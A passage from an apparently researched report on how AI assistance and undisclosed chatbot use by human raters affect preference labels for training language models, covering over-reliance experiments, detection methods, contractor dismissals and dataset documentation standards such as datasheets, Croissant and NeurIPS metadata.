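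Excluding one source on which the AI was almost always right, GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, only 0.4 points more than the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero. Even perfect routing could have gained at most 8.9 points, because the AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance.

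Xu and colleagues then offered help on the questions where the AI was least confident. Raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the AI's top answer was right. The 5.3-point rise on the remaining questions was not statistically significant.

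Xu and colleagues call this pattern overreliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition, which requires raters to do worse than they would have done alone. Accuracy where the AI was wrong did not fall, and may have risen slightly. The result is better described as raters adopting good suggestions without becoming much better at catching bad ones. The improvement is a clear gain for label accuracy but of very little use as an independent human check on the model, because most of it consists of answers the model had already given.

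Participants also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. On tedious questions, some accepted a wrong suggestion to save effort instead of checking it.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and sending people the 20% on which the AI's confidence was lowest. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one. This helped with long documents but failed completely on deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced subquestions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was acting suspiciously, so raters never got to judge that. The final answers are also hard to classify by origin, because a model wrote them partly from people's answers.

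The two studies contradict each other less than their headline numbers make it seem, because their raters did different tasks. On the items that were hardest for the AI, Jain and colleagues' raters scored about 11 points above it, while Xu and colleagues' raters scored about 9 points below it. In the first study, raters checked sentences with a search engine, which an attentive amateur can do. Many of the questions in the second were written to be difficult for experts, and the raters were not experts. As models improve, more tasks are likely to resemble those in the second study.

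### Who leaves the AI's mistakes in place

Averages also hide differences between raters. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied these differences in 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants typically saw a statement such as that a company's emissions in 2020 were 533 tonnes "according to the AI", and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person checked ten tables. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, and four of the other seven were wrong.

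The kind of error had the largest effect on whether raters caught it. They caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be found only by applying the rules about which emissions count, so a human check of this sort leaves most conceptual mistakes in place.

Some participants had also answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably were less accurate and left more wrong figures uncorrected, though they also rejected fewer correct ones. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But they couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else that sceptics have in common may explain it.

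Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This requirement made them flag fewer figures, so they missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was if anything slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for the other half. The extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept the figures shown, whether right or wrong. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor the quality of the first three figures had a clear effect.

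Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their results show who lets errors through and which errors they miss, but not how many of those errors the suggestions caused.

### Choosing between two answers

Tagging, scoring and fact-checking differ from preference labeling, and few experiments have studied preference labels themselves. An experiment could settle the question by showing some raters, but not others, an AI's verdict on which of two written answers is better, then comparing the two groups' labels. None of the experiments here does this. The Skywork comparison comes close, but it evaluated the reward model trained on the labels, not how many labels changed.

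*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest experiment with written answers. Its interface breaks two long answers into short claims, links similar claims across the two, and fades those that a model scores as less relevant to the user's question. It never recommends an answer. In a study with 160 people, the interface raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and by 6.4 when raters were unsure, while adding about 18 seconds per comparison. The result is encouraging for assistance that organises information and leaves the verdict to the rater, although the model still has some influence because it decides which claims look important.

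"Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels in a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, and those labels may be unreliable. When Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gave comparisons from the same dataset to 50 new raters, they agreed with its labels only 56.1% of the time, barely above chance. The interface may have helped people judge better, or it may only have helped them judge more like the original raters.

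Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, came closer to showing raters a verdict, though their raters compared pairs of short routes in a driving game rather than text. A route can be better because it has earned more points so far or because the driver made better decisions, and the two standards sometimes favour different routes. When the researchers displayed each route's score on one standard, raters' choices closely followed it. Training raters in one standard had a similar effect, and even rewording the question shifted choices in some settings. The researchers intended these shifts, and raters were following a standard they had been given. Still, the study shows that pairwise choices can change substantially while the options and the rules of the game stay the same.

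The tagging experiment's 41% does not predict how many preference labels suggestions would change. Unassisted raters had left out 60% of GPT-4's tags, so the suggestions had many decisions to change. A preference label has only two possible answers, so a rater who picks at random already agrees with the assistant half the time, and one who shares any of the assistant's preferences agrees more often. Suggestions could therefore switch fewer than half of the labels. Many of those will be close calls, though, where a rater has little reason to resist.

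Wu tested how firmly raters hold their choices. After raters had picked the better of two answers, the next page asked them to justify the choice, but in a fifth of cases it showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Raters noticed only 9% of 200 such swaps. One rater, who had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, went on to praise the "specific and accurate information" in the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet. Justifications for swapped answers were as long as those for unswapped answers and took as much time to write. A written justification, which the HelpSteer3 raters also had to supply, is therefore weak evidence of how a label came about. However, no AI gave advice in this experiment, and failing to notice a swap isn't the same as following a suggestion.

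The unassisted labels used for comparison may also be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters in two preference datasets contradicted themselves in systematic ways. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view of whether an answer was harmful. An experiment can still measure the assistant's influence, because random assignment spreads inconsistent raters evenly across the assisted and unassisted groups. Over-reliance is harder to measure because researchers must know when the assistant is wrong. They can know this for questions of fact, but for questions of taste or values, the unassisted label may be no closer to the truth than the assisted one.

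### What a record of assistance has to distinguish

If a dataset recorded only whether a rater had AI assistance, it would group together raters who were right 64% of the time and raters who were right about 45% of the time on the sentences that the AI got wrong. The record would be accurate but almost useless for estimating the AI's influence. To support any such estimate, it needs to include the form of the assistance, which could be a verdict, reasons, a confidence score, quotations or some mixture. It should preferably also include the exact content the rater saw, since a wrong verdict and a right one have opposite effects.

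How strongly a suggestion affects raters depends on the interface as much as on the words. A tag in a list and a tag already highlighted carry the same information, but raters agreed unanimously with the highlighted ones more often. The record should also include how much effort it takes to disagree, because having to type a correction made people accept more of what they saw.

*Order* covers both the sequence of the suggestions and whether the rater answered before seeing them. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people for a first decision before showing them the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. How items reach the rater also matters. If a routing rule sends people only the items on which the AI is unsure, an over-reliance rate measured on those items is weak evidence about the rest, and nobody can tell which items those were unless the rule is recorded.

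The rater's skill is the hardest of these to record, because it changes. A profile written at recruitment would not have shown that practice later made the assistance useless to these raters. Recording how many similar items each rater had already judged, with and without help, would at least let an analyst separate early labels from late ones.

Time on task is far easier to collect, but a quick answer may not mean that the rater just accepted the suggestion. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on the ones they got wrong.

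## Undisclosed AI use by raters

Even if a project forbids its raters to use AI, a rater may read a chatbot's verdict on a phone before clicking A. The developer then stores the label as unassisted, although the rater had AI assistance. If the rater copied the verdict without reading the answers, the label records the chatbot's preference, not the rater's.

The mistake also distorts comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters. In the earlier example, unassisted raters chose the suggested answer 60% of the time and assisted raters 80%, a difference of 20 points. Suppose a quarter of the raters in the unassisted group secretly consulted a similar assistant and also chose the suggested answer 80% of the time. The group's overall rate would be 65%, so the developers would measure a difference of only 15 points and underestimate how much the official assistant had changed the labels.

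### Dismissals among OpenAI's contractors

In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes the work of some OpenAI contractors, who read a real ChatGPT conversation, summarise what they think the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of replies. For the report on the dismissals, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox obtained further internal documents and spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects.

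The documents forbid contractors to use AI for their work. A guide for reviewers, who check other contractors' work, also bans them from using AI, including Grammarly and AI translation. It forbids detection software such as GPTZero, which it describes as unreliable. It tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and not to tell suspected contractors their reasons, because that could help them hide AI use better. The clues include repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very quick work. Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask each other whether the examples are AI-generated. One contractor said the answer is usually yes, which could mean that AI use is common or that people are quick to suspect it.

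The ban is well supported. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment. The number of dismissals is far less certain. Two anonymous contractors said that people had lost work for using AI, and one who admitted using it shared what they presented as their termination letter. The claim that "tons" of people have been caught, in a group of thousands, comes from one anonymous contractor.

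Most of the clues also concern the writing rather than the rating. A critique that reads like a chatbot's is evidence that a chatbot wrote it, but the rater may have chosen the rating first and asked the chatbot only to explain it.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described giving worthless labels without using AI. This person either paid no attention and chose at random, or picked the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two answers 75% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the overall rate falls to 72.5%. If one in ten instead always picks the opposite of what a careful rater would, it falls to 70%, which is twice the drop.

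The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That is plausible when several people judge each pair, as in HelpSteer3, whose merging rule can exclude two out of five raters. When only one person labels each pair, there are no other ratings to offset a sabotaged label. The sabotaged labels are entirely human, but labels copied from a decent chatbot would probably have been better.

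### How often researchers notice it

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had observed AI use in their data. This is a share of researchers, not of answers, and it could err in either direction. People who worry about AI use were more likely to take the survey, but others may have missed it in their own data. Among those with more than five years' experience of such studies, 60% had seen it. (Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.)

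How the 44 researchers handled the affected answers matters to anyone who reuses their data. They could report more than one action: 56.8% excluded the answers, 27.3% kept them with a flag, 25.0% set them aside for separate analysis, and 13.6%, or six researchers, kept them without special treatment. Of the researchers who kept such answers in the data, only those who flagged them passed their suspicion on to later users. Exclusion can remove genuine answers and miss AI answers, so later users need to know the criteria. Some researchers also acted against the workers. Of the 44, 38.6% rejected submissions, 38.6% blocked workers, and 29.5% took no action.

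Earlier studies tried to measure how many workers used AI. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. A classifier trained on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries labelled 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers on another platform, Prolific, used AI.

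In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that fewer than 10% did so very frequently. These studies show that undisclosed use was common soon after ChatGPT appeared. Their figures are poor estimates of use today, because chatbots are now much better and far more people use them.

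### A click has no style

These estimates are even less reliable for preference labels, because they all concern writing. Clicking on the better answer takes less work than writing a summary, so a rater may have less reason to use a chatbot, but a rater facing a long programming comparison could save a lot of effort by using one. The rate for preference labels might therefore be lower or higher than the rate for writing. A text classifier can't measure it, because the label "A" is the same whether the rater chose it or copied it from a chatbot.

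With enough labels from one source, patterns in the choices can help show whether an AI made them. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that compares judgments with features of the answers that AI judges tend to favour, such as length and polish. On HelpSteer3 comparisons, it reached an F1 score of .64 for a single label and .85 for sixteen labels known to share a source, where guessing would give about .50. Replacing the −3 to 3 scale with a plain choice between two answers lowered the score from .73 to .58, so developers who keep only the binary label lose much of the evidence.

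The detector did far better on HelpSteer2, where each judgment consists of several scores, but its F1 score there fell from .998 to .67 when the AI judgments came from a mixture of models. Models that people rate more highly were also harder to detect. These tests compared purely human judgments with purely AI ones, so a rater who consults a chatbot only on difficult items, and sometimes overrules it, should be even harder to detect.

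Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look instead for information that a rater adds beyond a model's labels. The developer first has a model label the items. Among items with the same AI label, the method measures how often a rater agrees with another rater on the same item, then subtracts how often their answers match across different items.

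Suppose we look only at comparisons where the model chose A. In half of them, A is better and careful raters choose it 90% of the time. In the other half, A has a subtle flaw and they choose it 30% of the time. Two careful raters agree 70% of the time on the same item and 52% of the time on different items picked at random, so each scores 0.18, the difference between the two rates. A rater who copies the model always chooses A, so they agree with a careful rater 60% of the time in both cases and score zero. Someone who clicks at random also scores zero, and a saboteur who reverses every careful choice scores −0.18. The method would therefore also expose 404 Media's fourth contractor, which no search for AI use could do.

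Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 preference comparisons, replacing some of the raters with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4. A randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for the other methods. But some real raters scored below the cheats' average. They may have been cheating too, or been given unusually hard items. The method also works best when the developer correctly guesses which model the cheats use, and it offers much weaker guarantees against raters who form their own view and then blend it with the AI's. It is a reasonable way to decide whose labels to re-check, but it is too error-prone to justify dismissing someone.

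### What the rater's behaviour can reveal

Speed is the easiest sign to collect, and 28 of the 44 researchers in the 2026 survey had noticed unusually fast work. Fast work is better evidence of haste than of AI use. Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions didn't make raters faster, and someone who has to question a chatbot may well take longer than someone who clicks at random. Velutharambath and colleagues think researchers should exclude very fast answers whatever the cause. That is sensible for a typed paragraph, but an expert can judge an easy pair in seconds.

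Copying is stronger evidence of AI use, because a rater who consults a chatbot in another tab will usually copy the prompt and both answers. But people also copy and paste for other reasons. Workers pasted text while writing 41 of the 46 Mechanical Turk summaries, yet the classifier, at its stricter setting, labeled 26 of those 41 as human-written. Many workers had pasted parts of the original abstract. A preference rater might copy code to run it or a phrase to search for it.

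Blocking copy and paste makes cheating harder but also removes a sign of it. In a pilot study that *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. An earlier version of the paper, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), reports that only 4.7% tried to do so after the researchers blocked copying and added other checks. A trap designed to make chatbots mention "hazelnut" caught 16 participants, only two of whom Google's bot detector had flagged as suspicious. A few others passed every check but submitted identical nonsensical answers. A rater can also get around a block on copying by photographing the screen with a phone.

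Software can also monitor other activity on the screen. Prolific's check for chatbot use looks for pasting and tab switching, but only on free-text questions. Its separate check for bots covers every type of question and looks for non-human behaviour. Neither would catch a person who reads a chatbot's verdict and then clicks the matching answer. More intrusive monitoring could record other windows, though not a second device, but it would reduce workers' privacy. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI, describes a Mercor worker who had to accept monitoring software on her computer to get the job. The *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* from the university WU Vienna recommends recording only how people enter text, such as by typing or pasting, and never sensitive content.

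A project can ask raters to justify each label in writing, then check the writing style for signs of AI use. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested how well such checks work when AI agents imitate real survey respondents. Detectors that scored each answer separately did little better than chance. Examining all of a respondent's answers together worked better, because the agents wrote answers of more even length and skipped fewer optional questions. But at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of real people, this method caught only 27.7% of the agents. If it performed equally well on 1,000 raters, 100 of whom had a chatbot write their justifications, it would flag about 28 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so about six in ten flags would be wrong.

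A correct flag can also mislead about who made the choice. A rater may choose carefully and ask a chatbot to tidy the explanation, or copy the chatbot's choice and explain it in their own clumsy sentences.

OpenAI's reviewers must find several signs of AI use, which should reduce false accusations because one innocent explanation rarely covers them all. But reviewers must also keep their reasons secret, which makes the remaining errors hard to correct. For example, a rater who copied code to run it can't explain this if nobody mentions the copying. Prolific advises researchers to consider a participant's explanation before rejecting flagged work. Although cheats may lie, this gives honest participants a chance to defend themselves.

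### Why a ban discourages disclosure

A wrongful dismissal costs workers a lot. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that the median wage was $15 an hour and that 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. The survey also suggests why some raters turn to AI. It found that 87% were regularly assigned tasks without adequate training, and that over half of those with a time target felt it was often too short for accurate work. Similarly, many of the participants who used AI in Zhang, Xu and Alvero's study said they did so when the instructions were unclear.

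If a project dismisses raters for using AI, a rater who used a chatbot on three labels out of a hundred has a strong reason to stay silent. Admitting it means losing the job, and such limited use is unlikely to be noticed. Raters who used AI will then answer "Did you use AI?" the same way as raters who didn't, and the developer never learns which three labels to mark as assisted.

The 2023 Prolific experiments give some evidence that workers hide their AI use. Of the 31 workers identified as AI users by strict signs, such as impossibly quick work or stray text from the ChatGPT website, only 11 admitted it. The researchers also randomly varied whether they asked workers not to use AI. Among workers who faced no technical obstacles, a direct request reduced admitted use from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of actual use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The request seems to have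 led more people to hide their AI use than to stop. However, each group had only about 80 people, and where copy and paste were disabled, admitted use was higher and estimated use lower with a direct request. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that strict measures may make people more reluctant to admit AI use afterwards.

### Bans or logged use

The best argument for a ban is that the developer is paying for human judgment, which a chatbot can't supply. If a rater merely passes on a model's verdict, the rater adds nothing, and the developer pays far more than it would to ask the model directly. If several raters consult the same chatbot, their agreement also means less. In the 2026 survey, 14 of the 120 researchers who gave a view said that AI use by online workers is never acceptable.

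Bans also have some effect. In 2023, asking people directly not to use AI and showing them the text as an image reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Few chatbots could read images then, so showing the text as an image would achieve less now. But among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those by workers told not to use AI kept fewer of the important terms from the abstract.

The argument for allowing AI is that if raters use an assistant inside the labeling interface, the project can record what it showed them. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest documenting which tool people used, what kind of help it gave and how far they relied on it, and treating this as context for analysis rather than grounds for exclusion. About half of the researchers who gave a view thought some AI help would be acceptable in some situations, such as polishing language or looking up facts. Skywork's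 protocol already allowed chatbots for preference labels.

Letting raters use the assistant will probably increase total AI influence, since people who would have obeyed a ban can now use it. The record may still be incomplete, because a rater who prefers another chatbot, or wants to hide how little work they do, can open one on a phone.

Whether to ban AI assistance or provide a logged assistant should depend on what the labels are for. A ban makes sense when the developer needs an independent human view, as with questions of taste or an unassisted control sample. Rules alone are hard to enforce, so in those cases it is worth paying for a supervised room or a small in-house team. For long technical comparisons, unaided raters struggle anyway, so giving them a logged assistant sacrifices less independence and gives the developer a far better record of how they used AI.

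A project that bans AI assistance could still let raters mark a label as assisted, pay them for it as usual and leave the label out of the unassisted set. Some raters would take advantage and mark everything, but the developer would see that at once and could move them to other work. The developer could then dismiss only raters who hide their AI use.

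## What dataset documentation records

A project that logs its raters' use of an AI assistant can know exactly who saw the assistant's suggestions. Someone who downloads the labels years later knows only what the developers wrote about the dataset, and most documentation describes the dataset as a whole.

### Datasheets

The best-known format is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a document on how it operates, how it tested and what it is good for. Their datasheet consists of questions in seven groups, from why someone made the dataset to who maintains it. Four questions bear on assisted labels:

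- "How was the data associated with each instance acquired?" The examples are direct observation, reports from people, and inference from other data, such as a model's guess.
- "What mechanisms or procedures were used to collect the data", and how did the creators validate them? The examples include manual work by people and software.
- "Who was involved in the data collection process", and how did the creators pay them? The examples are students, crowdworkers and contractors.
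- "Was any preprocessing/cleaning/labeling of the data done", and did the creators keep the raw data?

In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, raters might have seen an assistant's suggestion on half of the items. The developers could answer the second question with "Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers in a web interface," or they could add that on 5,000 items the interface showed a suggestion from a named model before the rater chose. Both answers are honest, but only the longer one reveals the assistance. None of the questions is about what raters could see while judging. The mention of a model's guess nearly covers this case, but it concerns values that a model produced, and here a person chose every label.

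Gebru and colleagues state that they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or as proof of what a dataset contains, so it would be unfair to fault datasheets for this gap. They also expected people in each field to add their own questions, and they mention a proposal to record the native language of people who label text. For preference data, adding one question would close most of the gap: what AI output about the judgment could raters see or consult, on which items, and when?

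Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators over what period they collected the data, which helps indicate whether raters used AI. If a dataset dates from before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, its raters are very unlikely to have consulted a capable chatbot on their own initiative. For later datasets, the developers can report only their rule on AI use and how they enforced it.

Gebru and colleagues advise dataset developers to read all the datasheet questions before collecting any data. They also oppose automating the answers, because they want developers to reflect. A team that first thinks about AI assistance when it writes up the dataset may find that nobody kept the AI's suggestions.

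Developers also have reasons to write the shorter answer. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet takes time and can expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. In trials at two large technology companies, product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in a separate section, so the researchers moved these questions into the other sections and asked for facts instead of legal judgments. A question about AI assistance would probably also work better if it were about the facts of the interface rather than whether the labels are "really" human.

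Datasheets remain standard advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter an organisation's registry without one.

### Croissant, a machine-readable format

A datasheet is prose, so nobody can search thousands of them for datasets with assisted labels. Croissant is a standard format for describing a dataset in a file that software can read. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains it. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds a vocabulary for "responsible AI", abbreviated to RAI. Several of its fields concern labelling:

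| Field | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Annotation protocol | What the labels are and how they came about, including the type of workforce |
| Annotation platform | The platform or tool that collected labels from people |
| Machine annotation tools | Software that labelled the data |
| Annotator demographics | Characteristics of the raters |
| Annotations per item | The number of human labels on each item |
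| Annotation analysis | How raters disagreed, and how the final labels relate to individual answers |

The last field goes beyond the original datasheet questions. It is the natural place to explain a merging rule like HelpSteer3's.

The separate fields for people and machines are poorly suited to AI-assisted labels. In one project, people might label half of the comparisons and a model the rest. In a second, a model might suggest an answer to every comparison, with people making the final decision. In a third, people might label every comparison without help, while a model only tags each prompt by topic. The documentation for all three would list a platform for people and a tool for machines, so a search of those two fields could not distinguish them.

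A careful developer could use the annotation protocol field to explain the difference, but the field holds free text, so a program can check little more than whether it is empty. MLCommons also acknowledges that traceability was not a focus of the first release. The specification allows information about individual records as well as whole datasets, but its worked examples describe whole datasets.

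The newer version, Croissant 1.1, can describe a dataset's lineage with PROV-O, an established vocabulary for recording which activities and agents produced something. The Open Data Institute (ODI) reports that more than 800,000 datasets on the hosting site Hugging Face carry Croissant metadata. The site generates these files automatically but fills in only the core fields, such as the name, licence and file structure. Someone has to add the RAI fields by hand, so the total doesn't show how many datasets document their labelling.

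### The NeurIPS form

Authors have a stronger reason to include metadata if a conference can reject their paper for leaving it out. In 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, made Croissant metadata files compulsory in its track for papers on datasets and evaluation. The track's chairs then extended the requirement to responsible AI (RAI) metadata, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*.

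The NeurIPS hosting guidelines list eight required entries. Five cover limitations, biases, sensitive information, use cases and social impact. The other three record whether the dataset contains synthetic data, which datasets it derives from, and which activities produced it. The NeurIPS call for papers only "requests" RAI fields, but the guidelines warn that missing answers may be grounds for rejection. The list omits the separate 2024 fields for annotation platform, rater demographics and machine annotation tools. Authors are supposed to describe teams, AI systems and platforms in the activities entry instead.

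The synthetic-data entry is a yes or no, and it is almost useless for finding out whether a person or a model chose the labels. Models write the answers in nearly all preference datasets, so the correct entry is "yes" whoever picked the better answer. HelpSteer3, whose raters could not use language models, would get the same "yes" as a dataset that GPT-4 labelled entirely. NeurIPS encourages authors to describe how they made the synthetic data but doesn't require it in this entry.

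The activities entry is much better. In NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, the online form for completing the file, authors can list up to five activities, such as collection, filtering and annotation, with up to four agents for each. They mark each agent's type, which may be human or synthetic. The guidance also covers a case very close to the assisted label, in which a language model labels the data first and people then review the labels. According to the guidance, authors should describe that interaction clearly, because the quality and bias of the final labels depend on both the model and the reviewers.

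An accurate entry for the verified Skywork pairs would list annotation as an activity, trained raters as human agents and chatbots as synthetic agents. Its description would say that raters could consult the chatbots but made the final choice. The HelpSteer3 entry would list raters as the only agents who compared answers, and its description would mention the ban on AI assistance. Readers could then tell the two datasets apart at once, which they couldn't do from the stored rows or the synthetic-data entry.

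The guidance is less clear about milder forms of help. Authors who showed raters retrieved quotations, or a model's critique without a verdict, may not consider this initial labelling and may leave it out. The form also has no question about whether raters saw the AI's output before or after making a first choice. An entry that mentions only "AI assistance" doesn't show whether raters saw evidence or verdicts, a difference that mattered greatly in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

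NeurIPS only weakly enforces documentation of how data was labelled. Reviewers get an automated report showing whether the metadata is present, and under the reviewing guidelines they should also use their own judgment and flag empty or placeholder text. But their compulsory check of the RAI metadata lists only biases, limits, intended use and sensitive information, so an entry such as "Crowdworkers labelled the data" would probably pass.

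The requirement also covers only new datasets submitted to this one track. According to the track's FAQ (NeurIPS, 2026), authors who only slightly process existing datasets don't have to supply Croissant files for them. Companies that train models on private labels don't submit those labels.

### Public preference datasets

How much a user can learn about the origin of a preference label depends on whether the documentation records who or what judged, whether the judge actually compared the two answers, and what the rule on AI assistance was. For most of the datasets below, this information comes from the short descriptions in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which combined public datasets to train a reward model. Each dataset's own paper may contain more, but people who reuse a combined dataset often work from summaries like these. The information for HelpSteer3 and Skywork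 comes from their own papers.

| Dataset | Who or what judged | How the comparison arose | Rule on AI assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | Choice between two answers | Not mentioned |
| SHP | Reddit users | Votes on separate comments | Not mentioned |
| HelpSteer | People | Scores for separate answers | Not mentioned |
| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | People | Choice between two answers | Not mentioned |
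| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Scores on four qualities | Does not apply |
| HelpSteer3 | People | Choice between two answers | Forbidden |
| Skywork, verified pairs | People | Choice between two answers | Allowed |

Label origin is clearest for UltraFeedback, the only dataset in the table whose labels all come from a model. Its description names the model and the four qualities it judged, which are instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For the first four datasets, Dong and colleagues list the annotator as "Human", which could describe labels made with or without AI assistance. The publication date helps for HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in April 2022, before ChatGPT, but not for HelpSteer, which dates from 2023.

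The summary of PKU-SafeRLHF leaves even basic facts unclear. Each pair has one preference for helpfulness and one for safety, and the summary says these signals "are merged through" a classification into 14 categories of harm. It doesn't specify whether people or software did the classifying.

The third column matters because the label "human" can be applied to a comparison that no human made. For SHP, Dong and colleagues took pairs of Reddit comments on the same post and treated the more popular one as chosen if its score was more than twice the other's. The voters may never have read both comments. HelpSteer's raters scored answers one at a time, and the answers were paired later.

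Building pairs from scores also spreads any influence on a rater across several pairs. If a prompt has four answers scored 4, 3, 2 and 1, they form six pairs, and each answer appears in three. If an assistant's comment persuades the rater to raise the last answer from 1 to 5, all three of its pairs reverse. The dataset then has three rows that look wrong, and readers can tell that they share a cause only if the documentation explains how the pairs were built.

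Large, well-documented collections of human preferences are rare. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He adds that data companies' default contracts often prohibit customers from publishing the data they buy. A developer that wants to document its labels openly may therefore lack permission to release them.

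### How mixing blurs the origin

Dong and colleagues trained their reward model on a pool of ten datasets, which became known by the name of their project, RLHFlow. They chose public data because human feedback was too expensive for most open projects. After removing about a tenth of the data, including pairs with nearly equal scores, they had 848,965 pairs. Their summary lists an annotator for each dataset:

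| Annotator listed | Datasets | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 526,107 | 62% |
| Human | 4 | 272,702 | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 50,156 | 6% |

These totals depend heavily on how one dataset, UltraInteract, is classified. It contributes 161,927 pairs on reasoning problems. The summary lists GPT-4 as its annotator, but according to the description, each pair contains a correct step or solution and an incorrect one. If a known answer or a program determined which was correct, these labels are not GPT-4's preferences in the way that UltraFeedback's are. Leaving UltraInteract out of the GPT-4 total lowers GPT-4's share from 62% to 43%.

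The same problem affects a smaller version of the pool. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) used eight of the ten datasets to train reward models that rely less on features such as length and flattery. GPT-4's share of the 796,391 pairs in those eight datasets is 45% if UltraInteract is counted separately and 66% if it is counted as GPT-4's work.

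The share of human labels also depends on whether one counts pairs or prompts. People labelled 32% of the pairs in the full pool, but those pairs come from 48% of the prompts. The gap arises mainly because UltraFeedback has several answers per prompt, which yield more than five pairs each time. Counting pairs is better for estimating how much each source affects an ordinary training run, since each pair adds its own term to the training loss. To judge how many different situations people's judgments cover, it is better to count prompts.

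Information also disappears as datasets pass from one project to the next. Ye and colleagues list the eight datasets with their sizes but without the annotator column. Their text mentions GPT-4 for UltraFeedback and two smaller datasets, but describes UltraInteract only as having "detailed annotations". When they set out the mathematics, they call the training data "a human preference dataset", the usual phrase in the field, although people labelled about a third of it according to the original summary.

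A similar slip appears in *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), which classified the human values in three public datasets. One of them, Alpaca GPT-4-LLM, consists of instructions and answers that GPT-4 wrote. The researchers joined each instruction to its answer and treated the result as a "complete human preference conversation". The classification may describe the text well, but it can't establish that people preferred those answers. The paper also reports that users had downloaded HH-RLHF at least 109,200 times and trained more than 156 models on it. Most users will never speak to anyone who ran the original project, so a fact missing from the documentation is effectively lost to them.

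### What the law requires

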